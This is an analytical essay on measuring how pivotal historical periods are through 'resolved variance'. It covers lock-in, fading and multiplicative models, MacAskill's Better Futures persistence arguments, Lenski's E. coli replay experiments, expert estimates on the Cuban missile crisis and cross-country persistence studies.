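In the three-period model, each period settled more than the one before, with shares rising from 23 to 29 to 48 per cent. This may be surprising, because early periods cause later ones and so might be expected to settle the most. Mogensen raises a similar puzzle about MacAskill's claim that people's influence has grown over time, since it is unclear how later people could have more influence than earlier ones if causes come before their effects. He answers that MacAskill counts only direct spending. People in the past affected the future partly by shaping the opportunities, abilities and goals of people alive today, and MacAskill's definition can class all of that as investment.

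The answer is different for resolved variance, because this measure doesn't separate spending from investment. A period's score depends only on how far it moves the current expectation. An early event may hardly move that expectation, either because its effects will fade or because its value depends on what happens later. The four models below separate these possibilities.

### When an early lock-in rules out later ones

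Suppose the future stays open until a lock-in occurs, and each period that begins with an open future has probability h of bringing one. Whenever it happens, the lock-in fixes V at a random value with mean μ and variance σ². Until then, the expected value of V stays at μ. The lock-in changes it to the value drawn, and the average square of that change is σ².

A lock-in can happen in period n only if the previous n − 1 periods passed without one, which has a probability of (1 − h)ⁿ⁻¹. Period n therefore resolves h(1 − h)ⁿ⁻¹σ² of the total σ², so

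Share of period n = h(1 − h)ⁿ⁻¹.

If h is 0.1, the first three periods settle 10, 9 and 8.1 per cent. The chance that the future is still open after seven periods is 0.9⁷ = 0.48, so the first seven together settle 52 per cent, however long the history lasts.

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill treated every century as equally likely, before considering the evidence, to be the most influential. Toby Ord replied in a comment that the probability should be lower for later centuries, partly because an early lock-in or existential catastrophe blocks later ones. If the chance per century, h, is constant and known, the probability falls exponentially, as in the formula above. If h is unknown, the probability falls more slowly, because a long wait is evidence that h is low. Suppose every value of h from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance that the lock-in comes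 in period n is then 1/(n(n + 1)), or 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. The first seven periods settle 87.5 per cent of the variance, but about 1 per cent remains after a hundred periods, compared with 0.003 per cent when h is known to be 0.1.

MacAskill answered that he and Ord were considering different propositions, because a century can be likely to bring a lock-in without being influential in MacAskill's sense. Ord's proposition is the relevant one for resolved variance.

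Despite blocking, a later period can be the most pivotal if the chance of a lock-in rises over time. Ord prefers to measure time by lives lived instead of years. Suppose the chance of a lock-in is 1 per cent for each unit of population, and the population starts at one unit and doubles every period. Period 1 then settles 1 per cent of the variance, and the share rises to a peak of 25 per cent in period 7. It falls after that because a lock-in has probably already happened.

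If h is constant, people who reach period 50 with the future still open face the same prospects as people in period 1. Their own period will settle 10 per cent of what remains, the next will settle 9 per cent, and so on. People in any open period can therefore truthfully say that their own period will settle more than any later one.

### When effects last and when they fade

Now suppose that nothing locks in, and V is the sum of independent shocks, one per period, all with mean zero and the same variance σ². A shock stays in the total once it has happened, so it moves the expected value of V by exactly its own size. Every period therefore resolves σ², and each of ten periods settles 10 per cent of the variance. The Shapley shares are also 10 per cent each, because the shocks have no joint effects.

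*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2022) gives an example in which the quality of a society's moral values might follow an unbiased random walk, moving up or down with equal probability in each period. If someone moves the society from +2 to +3, its expected position at every future time is one step higher than it would otherwise have been, although its actual position may soon fall back below +2.

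Effects can also fade. Let the state of the world in each period be nine-tenths of the previous state plus a new shock, and let V be the state at the end. A shock that happens k periods before the end has shrunk to 0.9ᵏ of its original size by then, and it moves the current expectation by that amount. Squaring gives a resolved variance of 0.81ᵏσ². In a long history the total is

σ² × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = σ² / 0.19.

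The last period therefore settles 19 per cent, and the last seven settle 1 − 0.81⁷, or 77 per cent. Events fifty periods earlier have almost no effect on V.

Two conditions in Tarsney's paper help explain fading. He considers attempts to put the world into a better state, such as one with constitutional protection for certain rights, when it would otherwise be in a worse one. For the effect to last, the better state has to be *persistent*, meaning that the world is unlikely to leave it in any given period. The worse state has to be persistent too, because the attempt achieves little if the improvement would soon have come anyway.

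If the world leaves the better state with probability a per period and the worse one with probability b, the effect of starting in the better state is multiplied by 1 − a − b each period. With a at 4 per cent and b at 6 per cent, the effect fades by a tenth each period, as in the model. It would fade just as fast if nobody ever abolished the rights (a = 0) and a country without them had a 10 per cent chance per period of adopting them (b).

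Effects might instead grow, since small changes in a complex system can produce very large differences later, as Tarsney points out. If each shock's effect grew by a tenth per period, the first seven periods of a long history would settle 74 per cent of the variance in the final outcome. Tarsney raises this sensitivity as a reason to doubt that anyone can predict an action's distant effects. It also suggests that early periods could be highly pivotal without offering much leverage.

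The forum discussion *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David…* summarises a distinction by the philosopher David Thorstad. An action's benefit may shrink rapidly to nothing, as in the fading model, or the action may have good and bad long-term effects that nobody can predict and that cancel out in expectation, which he calls washing out. Only the first reduces resolved variance, since a decision with unpredictable effects can still settle a great deal, as the hunter-gatherers' choice of valley did.

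The advantage of late periods in the fading model also depends on defining V as the final state. That definition makes sense if the last period's arrangements will continue through a very long future. If V is instead the sum of the states in all periods, an early shock contributes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or about ten times its original size, while the last shock counts only once. With the same shocks and rate of fading, an early period then settles about a hundred times as much variance as the last one.

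### When each period multiplies what came before

In the fourth model, V is the product of ten independent factors, one from each period, each with an average of 1 and a variance of 0.1. Since every future factor has an average of 1, the expectation of V after a period is the product of the factors so far. If that product is P before period n and that period's factor is X, the expectation changes by P(X − 1).

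The average of X² is its variance plus the square of its average, 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. The average of P² is therefore 1.1 multiplied by itself once for each earlier period, and

Resolved variance of period n = 0.1 × 1.1ⁿ⁻¹.

These scores add up to 1.1¹⁰ − 1 = 1.594. Period 1 settles 0.1, or 6 per cent of the total, and period 10 settles 0.236, or 15 per cent.

Later periods score more because their effects depend on how well earlier ones went. Suppose each period's factor is equally likely to be about 1.32 or 0.68. The second period then moves the expectation up or down by 0.42 after a good first period and by 0.22 after a bad one. Squaring gives the larger change extra weight, so the average squared change is 0.11, compared with 0.10 for the first period.

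The ten factors have identical roles in the product, so each has a Shapley share of 10 per cent. Each factor alone contributes 0.1 to the variance, for a total of 1. The other 0.594 comes from joint effects, and counting in order of time credits each of these to the last period involved. Someone who thinks every doubling of V is equally good would measure the logarithm of V instead. That turns the product into a sum, and the time-ordered shares are then also 10 per cent each.

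An essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse in MacAskill's series *Better Futures* (2025) treats the value of the future as a product of factors, although the factors aren't periods. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a forum post, objects that these factors are always positive, whereas a future full of suffering could be worse than nothing. Simply allowing negative factors wouldn't solve the problem, because two of them would multiply to give a positive value.

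A series of hazards also has the form of a product. Suppose a civilisation faces ten hazards, one per period, each with a 1 in 11 chance of ending it, and V is 100 if it survives them all and 0 otherwise. The expectation starts at 38.6. Period 1 moves it to 0 or 42.4, while period 10, if the civilisation gets that far, moves it from 90.9 to 0 or 100. The first period again resolves 6 per cent of the variance and the last 15 per cent.

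This limits what follows from Ord's point. Extinction in period 1 blocks every later hazard, as a lock-in does, yet the last hazard settles the most. The chance of reaching each hazard is 10/11 of the chance of reaching the one before, but the stakes are 1.1 times as large, and the variance is proportional to the square of the stakes. The score is therefore multiplied by (10/11) × 1.1² = 1.1 from each period to the next. In the lock-in model the stakes stay the same, so the score falls from each period to the next.

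Early extinction risks do settle more if a civilisation accumulates value as it goes. Let V be the number of periods it survives, with a 10 per cent chance of extinction in each and no final period. At the start of any period, a surviving civilisation can expect to survive nine more. Extinction removes all nine, and survival adds one to the expected total, so the average squared change is 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1 = 9. The civilisation is a tenth less likely to reach each period than the one before, so the first three periods settle 10, 9 and 8.1 per cent of the variance in V, the same shares as in the lock-in model.

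### Persistence and interaction

| Model | Period 1 | Period 5 | Period 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-in with a 10 per cent chance per period | 10% | 6.6% | 3.9% |
| Lasting shocks that add up | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Shocks that fade by a tenth per period | 3% | 8% | 22% |
| Factors that multiply | 6% | 9% | 15% |

The lock-in history continues after period 10, with 35 per cent of its variance still unsettled. The other three end there.

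Whether early or late periods settle more therefore depends on how long effects last and how periods interact, not only on which came first. If an early event's effects fade, a larger share of the variance goes to later periods, however credit is divided. If its effects last but their value depends on later events, the answer also depends on how credit for the interaction is divided.

Counting in order of time always favours late periods in this second respect. If the periods' chance events are independent, the first period's score is at most its Shapley share, and the last period's score is at least its Shapley share. Even in the lock-in model, where period 1 has the largest score, its Shapley share is larger than that score, because what happens in period 1 determines whether later draws matter.

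The most pivotal period can also fall in the middle of history. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* quotes a passage from *The Abolition of Man* in which the writer C. S. Lewis described "one dominant age". Lewis argued that each generation has power over its successors but weakens the power of its predecessors by changing what they left behind. A generation that learned to make its descendants whatever it pleased would be the best at resisting the past and controlling the future. He imagined this happening in the hundredth century. The last generations would have the least power, since they would live under other people's plans and have few successors of their own.

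Combining fading with a lock-in gives a similar history. Suppose shocks fade by a tenth per period for a hundred periods, and then the state of the world stops changing. The periods' shares of the variance rise to 19 per cent in period 100, then drop to zero. If the people of period 100 could also discard everything they had inherited, their period would settle all the variance. Lewis added that only a small minority of the dominant generation would hold this power, so even then most people alive would have little leverage.

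### Persistence in the Better Futures essays

In his series published by the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill mainly argues that making good futures better may be as important as preventing extinction. A common reply is that, apart from extinction, the effects of present actions will fade over long periods. He responds in the fourth essay, *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by looking for effects that could easily have failed to occur, would last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future, and would predictably change that future's expected value. These three criteria correspond to contingency, persistence and significance in his earlier framework.

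His central estimate is that the expected variance in the future's value will fall "by about a third this century", mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The average fall in variance equals resolved variance, so he expects this century to settle about a third of what is now open. A later century could still settle more. The next century would settle 22 per cent of the present variance if it too settled a third of what remained, but 67 per cent if it brought a complete lock-in.

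The estimate depends heavily on AI. MacAskill thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with human-level abilities in all areas, will probably arrive this century and set off explosive technological growth. In a forum summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go…*, he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over one in three.

His main mechanism is an institution that AGI enforces. A dominant government could train an AGI to uphold a constitution and give it control of the police and army. The government could store copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had the same goals. Other mechanisms would stop the turnover of people and ideas that has made past arrangements fade. Rulers might live indefinitely, parents and companies might choose the values of the beings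 they create, and believers might modify their own minds so that they could never doubt. There would also be fewer disruptions, because most inventions would already exist and one power might have no rivals.

In terms of the models, MacAskill predicts that a fading history will become a locked-in one. He accepts for the sake of argument that almost nothing in the past had lasting effects, but replies that history can still settle, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it lands in a slot. But he thinks some past effects did last. Early inventions, for example, made all later technological progress happen sooner and every subsequent generation richer.

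A commenter on the forum summary argues more simply that values and institutions will change more slowly after a burst of rapid growth, because technology, economic growth and population cause much of that change and will all slow down. The size of the burst also matters. If ten shocks add up and one is three times as large as each of the others, its period settles half the variance.

MacAskill also argues that a regime could become permanent even if it couldn't last forever at the start. Leaders who are secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It requires their risk of losing power in each stretch to keep falling. At a constant risk of 10 per cent per stretch, they would eventually lose power. If the risk halved each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, they would have an 81 per cent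 chance of keeping power forever.

One of his examples shows how hard it can be to date the hinge. He suggests that the American founders may turn out to have influenced the very long run if the United States leads in developing superintelligence and AGI then enforces institutions based on the founders' liberal values. Suppose the founding was equally likely to make good or bad values prevail, and a later period has a 10 per cent chance of locking in whichever prevailed. V is 100 if good values are locked in, 0 if bad values are, and 50 if neither are.

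The founding moves the expected value from 50 to either 55 or 45, which resolves 25 of the total variance of 250. If each period is credited with the variance it resolves in order of time, the founding settles 10 per cent and the later period 90 per cent. But the later period explains none of the variance on its own, because a lock-in of unknown values also has an expected value of 50. The remaining 225 is therefore a joint effect of the two periods. If they share it equally, the founding is credited with 55 per cent of the total variance and the later period with 45 per cent.

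MacAskill also doubts that extinction is uniquely permanent. He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. Even if none did, aliens might settle this part of the universe. He suggests that if such civilisations would be as good on average as a human one, preventing extinction might be worth 75 per cent less than it seems. With a quarter of the stakes, an extinction risk would resolve a sixteenth as much variance, because variance scales with the square of the stakes.

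A LessWrong commenter on the same post doubts that one culture could stay dominant once people had settled many star systems. Signals can't travel faster than light, so distant societies would have too little contact to keep from diverging. But that doesn't necessarily make later periods more pivotal, because independent changes in many places tend to cancel out. Suppose one shock affects everyone before a hundred systems separate, and each system then has an independent shock of the same size every period. If the effects of all these shocks fade by a tenth per period, and V is the average state of the systems ten periods after they separate, the shared period settles 72 per cent of the variance in V.

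*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* raises the most serious objection. It accepts that such effects could be path-dependent and persistent but finds no evidence that they would predictably change expected value. Reducing the variation among possible futures might hardly change how good they are on average. For example, immortal rulers could entrench their mistakes, or they could live long enough to learn from them.

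The objection, taken literally, is incompatible with MacAskill's estimate. A third of the variance in the three-period model is 832, and settling it would typically move the expectation by about 29, from 48. So if the estimate is correct, events this century will change the expected value of the future a great deal. But his mechanisms mainly show that certain features of society, such as who rules and what they believe, could last. Fixing those features settles V only to the extent that some alternatives are better than others. MacAskill gives the figure of a third as his own view, without a calculation, so the objection is a good reason to doubt it.

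Even if the estimate is right, we may not know which outcomes to aim for. MacAskill gives some reason to expect a global dictatorship to be worse than the alternatives. The people most likely to seize power over the whole world are also more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and they wouldn't have to defend their moral views to anyone. He says much less about whether immortality would make the future better or worse.

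## What replay experiments and historical studies can measure

MacAskill's estimate that this century will settle about a third of the variance is hard to support with data, because resolved variance is an average over possible histories and we have records of only one. Biologists can rerun a history by freezing bacteria and thawing them years later. For human affairs, researchers have instead asked experts when an outcome became inevitable, or measured how well the distant past predicts the present. These studies concern much smaller outcomes than the fate of civilisation, but each estimates something that resembles resolved variance.

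### Restarting bacteria from the freezer

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor. His laboratory moved them to fresh broth every day and froze samples every 500 generations. The broth contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. Just before generation 31,500, one population evolved a weak ability to eat citrate. Improved versions followed, and shortly after generation 33,000 the population grew several-fold. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) reported in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that after 30 years none of the other eleven populations had evolved the ability.

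In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) asked why the ability to feed on citrate took so long to evolve. It might depend on one extremely rare mutation that could have come at any time, or on a mutation that works only in cells already carrying certain earlier ones. They thawed clones (each descended from a single cell) from different points in the population's history, then returned some to the experiment's daily routine and spread others on plates where citrate was the food. National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* explains that if the mutation was just rare, early clones should have evolved the ability as often as late ones.

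*The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) reports no citrate-eaters among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells from 60 clones taken from the first 15,000 generations. If the rate in those clones had been as high as one in three trillion, there would have been only a 5 per cent chance of finding none. Later clones produced citrate-eaters significantly more often, and the researchers concluded that a preparatory mutation had occurred by generation 20,000. It raised the rate from practically zero to a level that was still very low.

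The laboratory had already run one replay by accident. In January 2003 a researcher noticed that this population's flask had turned unusually cloudy, and the laboratory discarded the population in case it was contaminated. In March the laboratory restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000, and within three weeks the flask was cloudy again. The sample must already have contained citrate-eaters, so the outcome was probably close to certain by that generation.

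### Turning replays into resolved variance

Let V be 1 if a population evolves the ability within some fixed time and 0 if it doesn't. The proportion of replays from a given generation that succeed then estimates the current expectation of V at that generation, which is the quantity used to define resolved variance.

But the definition also requires averaging over the ways things could have gone, and the replays started from only one population, which the researchers chose because it had succeeded. Suppose a population has no chance of success without the preparatory mutations. Both columns in the table below are consistent with one success in twelve.

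| | Preparation is common | Preparation is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of preparation | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Chance of success once prepared | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Overall chance of success | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Share of variance settled by preparation | 27% | 64% |
| Share settled afterwards | 73% | 36% |

Researchers can estimate the second row by replaying the successful population, but to estimate the first row they would have to restart the other eleven populations too.

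Even so, replays from one population can put an upper limit on the share of the variance that preparation settles. If q is the chance of preparation and r the chance of success afterwards, that share is r(1 − q)/(1 − qr), which can't exceed r. If only one in ten prepared populations succeeds in the time allowed, preparation settles at most 10 per cent of the variance.

This is compatible with Blount's conclusion that the ability was contingent on the population's history. The population would not have evolved the ability without the preparatory mutations, so those mutations made a large counterfactual difference even if they resolved little of the uncertainty about the outcome.

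The real sequence involved more than two steps. When Blount and his collaborators sequenced 29 clones, they found at least three branches that had coexisted for more than 10,000 generations before the ability to use citrate appeared in one of them. The branches differed in how readily they evolved it, but all three contained clones that could, which implies several preparatory mutations. In the last step, a DNA duplication placed a silent citrate-transport gene next to a switch that is on when oxygen is present. So the chance of success may not have jumped in any single generation.

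Leon and colleagues attribute part of the delay to competition from other beneficial mutations. In their account, the lineage had to keep its potential to use citrate until that competition subsided. If so, a population could lose this potential as well as gain it, and some of the other eleven populations may have lost most of their chance early on. Such losses would also settle the outcome, but replays from the successful population can't detect them.

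### The conditions of a replay

A replay estimates the chance of an outcome under its own conditions, and different conditions can give a very different estimate. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, defend an earlier study in which their group grew *E. coli* with citrate and little or no other food. The bacteria repeatedly evolved the ability to eat citrate, and the first mutations took as few as 12 generations. They acknowledge that only one population in Lenski's experiment has evolved this ability, but they dispute what this implies about evolution in general.

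Both results can be correct, because they give the chance of the same outcome under different feeding regimes. In human history, nobody holds the regime fixed. If the food supply might also have changed, the current expectation has to average over possible food supplies, and whatever determined the food supply might turn out to be pivotal.

Accidents from outside cause a related problem. After the citrate-eaters took over, bacteria that couldn't eat citrate survived beside them for more than 10,000 generations and then died out. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, suspected that the citrate-eaters had outcompeted them. They restarted the population 20 times from each of two samples frozen before the extinction, and the bacteria that couldn't eat citrate survived in all 40 replays. They inferred that something had disturbed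 the conditions in the laboratory. Survival in all 40 replays is still consistent with an extinction risk of up to about 7 per cent, so the result doesn't prove that the risk was negligible. But if the inference is right, undisturbed replays would leave out the event that caused the extinction, however many were run.

The result also depends on how long an experiment lasts. Blount describes a study of bryozoans, tiny sea animals that live in colonies, in which two useful structures depended on the earlier evolution of certain spines. The structures first appeared 22 million and 33 million years after the spines, but each then evolved several times independently. If V records whether a structure *ever* evolves, the outcome may have been nearly certain all along, with hardly any variance to resolve, but there was much more to resolve if V records whether it evolves within ten million years.

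The biologist Geerat Vermeij, whose work Blount also reviews, examined 78 major innovations in the history of life and found that 55 had evolved more than once. The 23 that seem to have evolved only once are older on average, so evidence of other origins may have disappeared. MacAskill's suggestion that another species might build a civilisation if humans died out depends on the same distinction between delay and permanent loss.

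### Separating history from chance

Travisano, Mongold and colleagues (1995), in *Experimental Tests of the Roles of Adaptation, Chance, and History in Evolution*, came closer to measuring resolved variance itself. They took a clone from each of Lenski's twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and founded three new populations from each clone. They kept all 36 on a different sugar, maltose, for 1,000 generations, and measured the bacteria's fitness and cell size.

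They attributed the change in the average of all 36 populations to adaptation, the differences between groups with different founders to history, and the differences between populations with the same founder to chance. If V is a population's final fitness or cell size, history in this sense is the variance in V that the glucose period resolved, chance is the variance that the maltose period resolved, and the two add up to the total variance.

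Before reading these figures off the data, researchers have to correct for chance differences among the group averages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the variance among populations with the same founder is 6 and the variance among the twelve group averages is 10. Even if the founders had been identical, averages of three populations would have varied by chance, with a variance of 6/3 = 2. Subtracting this from 10 leaves 8 for history. Chance accounts for 6, so the glucose period resolved 8/14, or 57 per cent, of the total variance. Researchers also have to subtract measurement error, so they measure each population several times.

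Adaptation doesn't appear in this total. If every population was bound to improve on maltose, the expectation at the start already included the rise in average fitness, even though that rise may be the experiment's most striking result. A century of steady, predictable progress would likewise resolve no variance, even if it left people much better off.

In the experiment, all the populations reached similar fitness on maltose, regardless of their history or later chance events. History and chance mattered more for cell size, which was only weakly related to fitness. One trait of a population can therefore be almost settled in advance while another is still open. Similarly, a historian who found that an early era had no lasting effect on prosperity couldn't conclude that it had none on religion.

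Differences can also stay hidden. Blount cites this experiment as part of the evidence that populations with similar fitness in one environment may have very different fitness in another. If there was some chance that the environment would change, an event that produced a hidden difference resolved some variance, even if nobody measuring fitness at the time would have noticed.

In *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history*, Smith, Smith and colleagues extended the method by separating the effects of distant ancestry from those of recent adaptation. They found that both affected fitness, but only recent history did so predictably. With more layers of history, such an experiment could in principle assign resolved variance to each period in a sequence.

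Biologists use "contingency" for both of the quantities that Travisano and his colleagues measured. *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* distinguishes dependence on the preceding state from the possibility of different outcomes from the same state. Dependence alone doesn't create variance. Suppose every population is certain to acquire mutation A, and mutation B is useful only to cells that have A. B is then contingent on A, but acquiring A resolves no variance, because it was certain to happen. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* defines contingency as this kind of dependence, so it can report a great deal of contingency alongside extreme similarity between populations.

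The 2018 review *Contingency and determinism in evolution* concluded that laboratory replays often repeat themselves, at least in which genes change, if not in the exact mutations. It also found that history matters more as lineages accumulate differences. The method works for all these questions because the twelve populations are alternative histories of a single starting point, and human history has no such replicates.

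### Dating the end of the Cuban missile crisis

One substitute is to ask experts to imagine the copies. In an experiment reported in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001), specialists considered the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They estimated how likely the crisis was to end peacefully as of each successive day, and when a peaceful end became inevitable. They also judged how likely any more violent ending was, and when all such endings became impossible.

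If V is 1 for peace and 0 for violence, the first set of answers gives the expected value of V on each day of the crisis. Historians rarely produce anything so close to what is needed to apply the variance view. Each answer also gives the variance remaining on that day, which is 0.25 when the chance of peace is 50 per cent and 0.16 when it is 80 per cent.

Like the daily prices from the Clinton–Obama contest, the curve doesn't show how much any one day settled. Suppose the chance of peace rose from 50 to 80 per cent in a day. If the day could have gone only one other way, leaving the chance of peace at x, its resolved variance was 0.3 × (0.5 − x). If the alternative was immediate war, x was 0 and the day resolved 0.15, or 60 per cent of the variance open at the start of the day. If the alternative was a slight setback that left the chance of peace at 45 per cent, the day resolved 0.015, or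 6 per cent. Experts could estimate x as well, and a historian would need those estimates to calculate resolved variance.

Tetlock and Lebow found that specialists' answers depended on how they asked the question. When specialists considered all the violent endings together, their probabilities for peace and violence added up to roughly 1. A second group considered separate kinds of violent ending, based on factors such as whether fighting stayed in the Caribbean and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. Their probabilities for the separate kinds added up to much more than the first group's probability for violence as a whole, which brought their total for peace and violence to well over 1. They also thought violence remained possible until later in the crisis than the first group did.

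Suppose that, on a given day, one group puts the chance of peace at 70 per cent and violence at 30 per cent, while another group estimates each violent ending separately and its estimates add up to 60 per cent. Scaling 70 and 60 down to total 100 lowers the chance of peace to 54 per cent. The remaining variance rises from 0.21 to 0.25, and the date at which the outcome looked settled moves later.

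It isn't obvious which answer to trust. People who know how a crisis ended tend to forget how else it might have gone, and spelling out the alternatives may correct for this. But vivid scenarios can seem more likely than they are, and if the probabilities add up to 130 per cent, at least one of them must be wrong. Scaling them down to total 100 per cent makes them coherent, but not necessarily accurate.

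Asking more specialists wouldn't necessarily help either. Tetlock and Lebow found that experts who were committed to a general theory of politics and preferred settled explanations were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly taken another course. Someone who believes that nuclear deterrence reliably prevents war will give an earlier date for when a peaceful end to the crisis became inevitable than someone who doesn't. That date then reflects the theory as much as the evidence about October 1962. Probabilities that people recorded during a crisis at least can't be influenced by its outcome, though they depend on what those people knew.

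The curve also treats all violent endings alike. Suppose that on some day the chances are 70 per cent for peace, 25 per cent for a limited clash and 5 per cent for nuclear war, and that these outcomes are worth 100, 90 and 0. The expected value is 92.5. If news then rules out a limited clash and leaves the other two in the same proportion, the chance of peace rises to 93 per cent, and the experts' curve makes the crisis look nearly over. But the expected value rises only to 93.3, because nuclear war has also become more likely.

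### Technology in 1000 BC and incomes today

Economists have tried to measure the influence of much earlier periods. Comin, Easterly and Gong (2010) asked whether the wealth of nations was determined in 1000 BC. They recorded which technologies people used in 1000 BC, AD 0 and AD 1500 in the territory of each of more than a hundred present-day countries. They looked for 12 technologies at each of the two earlier dates, including iron tools and wheeled vehicles, and 24 in 1500, including printing and ocean-going ships. A country's score was the average across sectors such as farming and transport.

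They then calculated how much of the variation in income per person in 2002 each score could predict. (They used the logarithm of income, so that doubling a poor country's income counts as much as doubling a rich one's.)

| Date of technology | Predicted by technology in the same place | Predicted by technology where people's ancestors lived |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 BC | 3% | 12% |
| AD 0 | 0% | 11% |
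| AD 1500 | 18% | 50% |

The columns differ because of migration. The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand were among the places with the simplest technology in 1500 and are now among the richest. Most of their people descend from settlers who brought their own technology. The second column is based on the ancestors of today's population.

The ancestry figures in that column rely on records of migration after 1500, so the column does not show that 12 per cent of the outcome was decided by 1000 BC, 50 per cent by 1500 and the other half since. Nobody in 1500 could have known that European diseases would devastate the Americas and open them to settlers, but the 50 per cent includes information about that. Someone predicting from the technology of each place in 1500 alone would have accounted for 18 per cent.

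The figures for successive dates also don't accumulate as resolved variance does. A complete history up to AD 0 includes everything that had happened by 1000 BC, so it explains at least as much about the present. But each score covers only a dozen technologies at a single date, and in both columns the score for AD 0 predicts slightly less than the score for 1000 BC. To measure what the intervening thousand years added, one would need to know how much better the two scores predict together than the earlier score does alone.

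The reason for the persistence is also uncertain. Old technology may make new technology easier to adopt, as when clockmaking skills later helped people build precise factory machinery. Or some places may always have offered better returns on new technology, in which case the scores for 1000 BC only reflect an advantage that already existed.

The correlations between dates give some support to the second explanation. The correlation is 0.62 between the scores for 1000 BC and AD 0, and 0.69 between the scores for AD 0 and 1500. If technology at each date depended linearly on technology at the previous date alone, the correlation between 1000 BC and 1500 should be about 0.62 × 0.69 = 0.43, but it is 0.69. Errors in the scores for AD 0 could explain part of the gap, but so could a lasting advantage that affected all three dates.

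Comin and colleagues tested for this by comparing sectors within countries. After accounting for each country's average level of technology and the lasting strengths of its individual sectors, they still found that sectors with more advanced technology at one date tended to have more advanced technology later. A country-wide advantage, such as good institutions, can't explain this pattern. The result supports the view that technology builds on itself, but it doesn't show how much of the difference in income arose that way.

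### Kelly's objection to persistence studies

The economic historian Morgan Kelly raised a more basic doubt about such regressions in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Neighbouring countries resemble each other in many ways, such as climate, religion and income, so a hundred countries are not a hundred independent observations. Kelly examined 27 studies of persistence from leading journals and replaced their historical variables with artificial noise that varied smoothly across the map. In many of the studies, the noise predicted the modern outcome about as well as the real historical variable did.

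Two unrelated variables measured in 100 independent countries will, on average, seem to explain about 1 per cent of each other's variation. If the countries behave like ten independent blocs, the average rises to 11 per cent, about the same as the ancestry figures for 1000 BC and AD 0. A figure of 50 per cent or more would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time with ten blocs, and practically never with 100 independent countries.

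Comparisons within continents give these results some support. When Comin and colleagues allow for continental differences, the estimated effect of technology in 1000 BC on technology in 1500 falls from 0.78 to 0.24, and the effect of technology in AD 0 falls from 0.78 to 0.36. Both remain statistically significant. But neighbours within a continent also resemble each other, so these controls only partly answer Kelly's objection. Comin and colleagues themselves say that the associations between technology at the two earliest dates and income in 2002 aren't robust.

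### Variation across countries and across possible histories

Even flawless statistics would measure variation between countries in the one history that took place, whereas resolved variance is about how different the world might have been. The two can be completely unrelated. For example, suppose the world has two countries, each of which ends up with an income of 10 or 0, and V is their average income.

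| What happens early on | Final incomes | Share of variation between countries that early events predict | Variance of V that early events settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss picks which country becomes rich | 10 and 0, or 0 and 10 | 100% | 0 |
| A coin toss decides whether both become rich | 10 and 10, or 0 and 0 | No variation to predict | 25 |
| Geography makes the first country rich | 10 and 0 | 100% | 0 |

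In the first world, the coin toss greatly affects each country, but the average is 5 whichever way it lands. A persistence study would show a strong effect from an early event of this kind. In the second, the toss fully determines V, but a comparison between countries would not detect its effect because it affected both equally. In the third, early events predict incomes perfectly but resolve no uncertainty, because only one history is possible.

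The Industrial Revolution illustrates the problem with the second world. If it might never have happened, or might have come a thousand years later, it probably changed humanity's average income far more than it changed any country's rank. A regression across countries measures which places benefited most, but not how much poorer they all might have been without it.

Lenski's populations are independent runs of the same process from the same starting point. Countries start with different coasts and crops, and they trade with, copy and conquer one another, so comparing them is less like replaying history. Even if countries were independent, comparing them would measure the uncertainty about one country, not about the world. If a hundred countries had independent incomes, each with a variance of 25, their average income would have a variance of only 0.25.

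### From a measured outcome to long-run value

Researchers can observe citrate use, cell size, the end of a crisis and income in 2002, but they can't observe the value of the whole future, V, because no study of the past can include how the future turns out. They could instead measure how far a period settled something observable and then estimate how much that thing matters to V. If a period completely determined which of two political systems prevailed, but the difference between the systems accounted for only 4 per cent of the variance of V, the period settled 4 per cent of V through that route. The historical study would support the claim that the period determined which system prevailed, but the 4 per cent estimate would rest on ethics and guesswork about the distant future.

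Biologists can ignore this problem because they choose the trait and wait to measure it. Blount says that contingency should depend on both the probabilities of the alternative outcomes and how significantly they differ, and variance combines both. But everyone can agree on how bacteria that can eat citrate differ from bacteria that can't, while people don't all agree on how valuable different human futures would be.

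Another approach is to measure how quickly the past loses its influence and extend the trend, but this works poorly on the technology data. Scores in 1000 BC predict 39 per cent of the variation in scores a thousand years later. If influence kept fading at that rate, they would predict about 10 per cent of the variation in 1500, after 2,500 years. They actually predict 47 per cent. Yet they predict only 3 per cent of the variation in incomes in 2002, partly because incomes aren't the same thing as technology scores and partly because of the mass migration after 1500. A trend estimated from the first thousand years would have missed both the long persistence and its sudden end, and claims about the hinge of history need trends that hold for millions of years.
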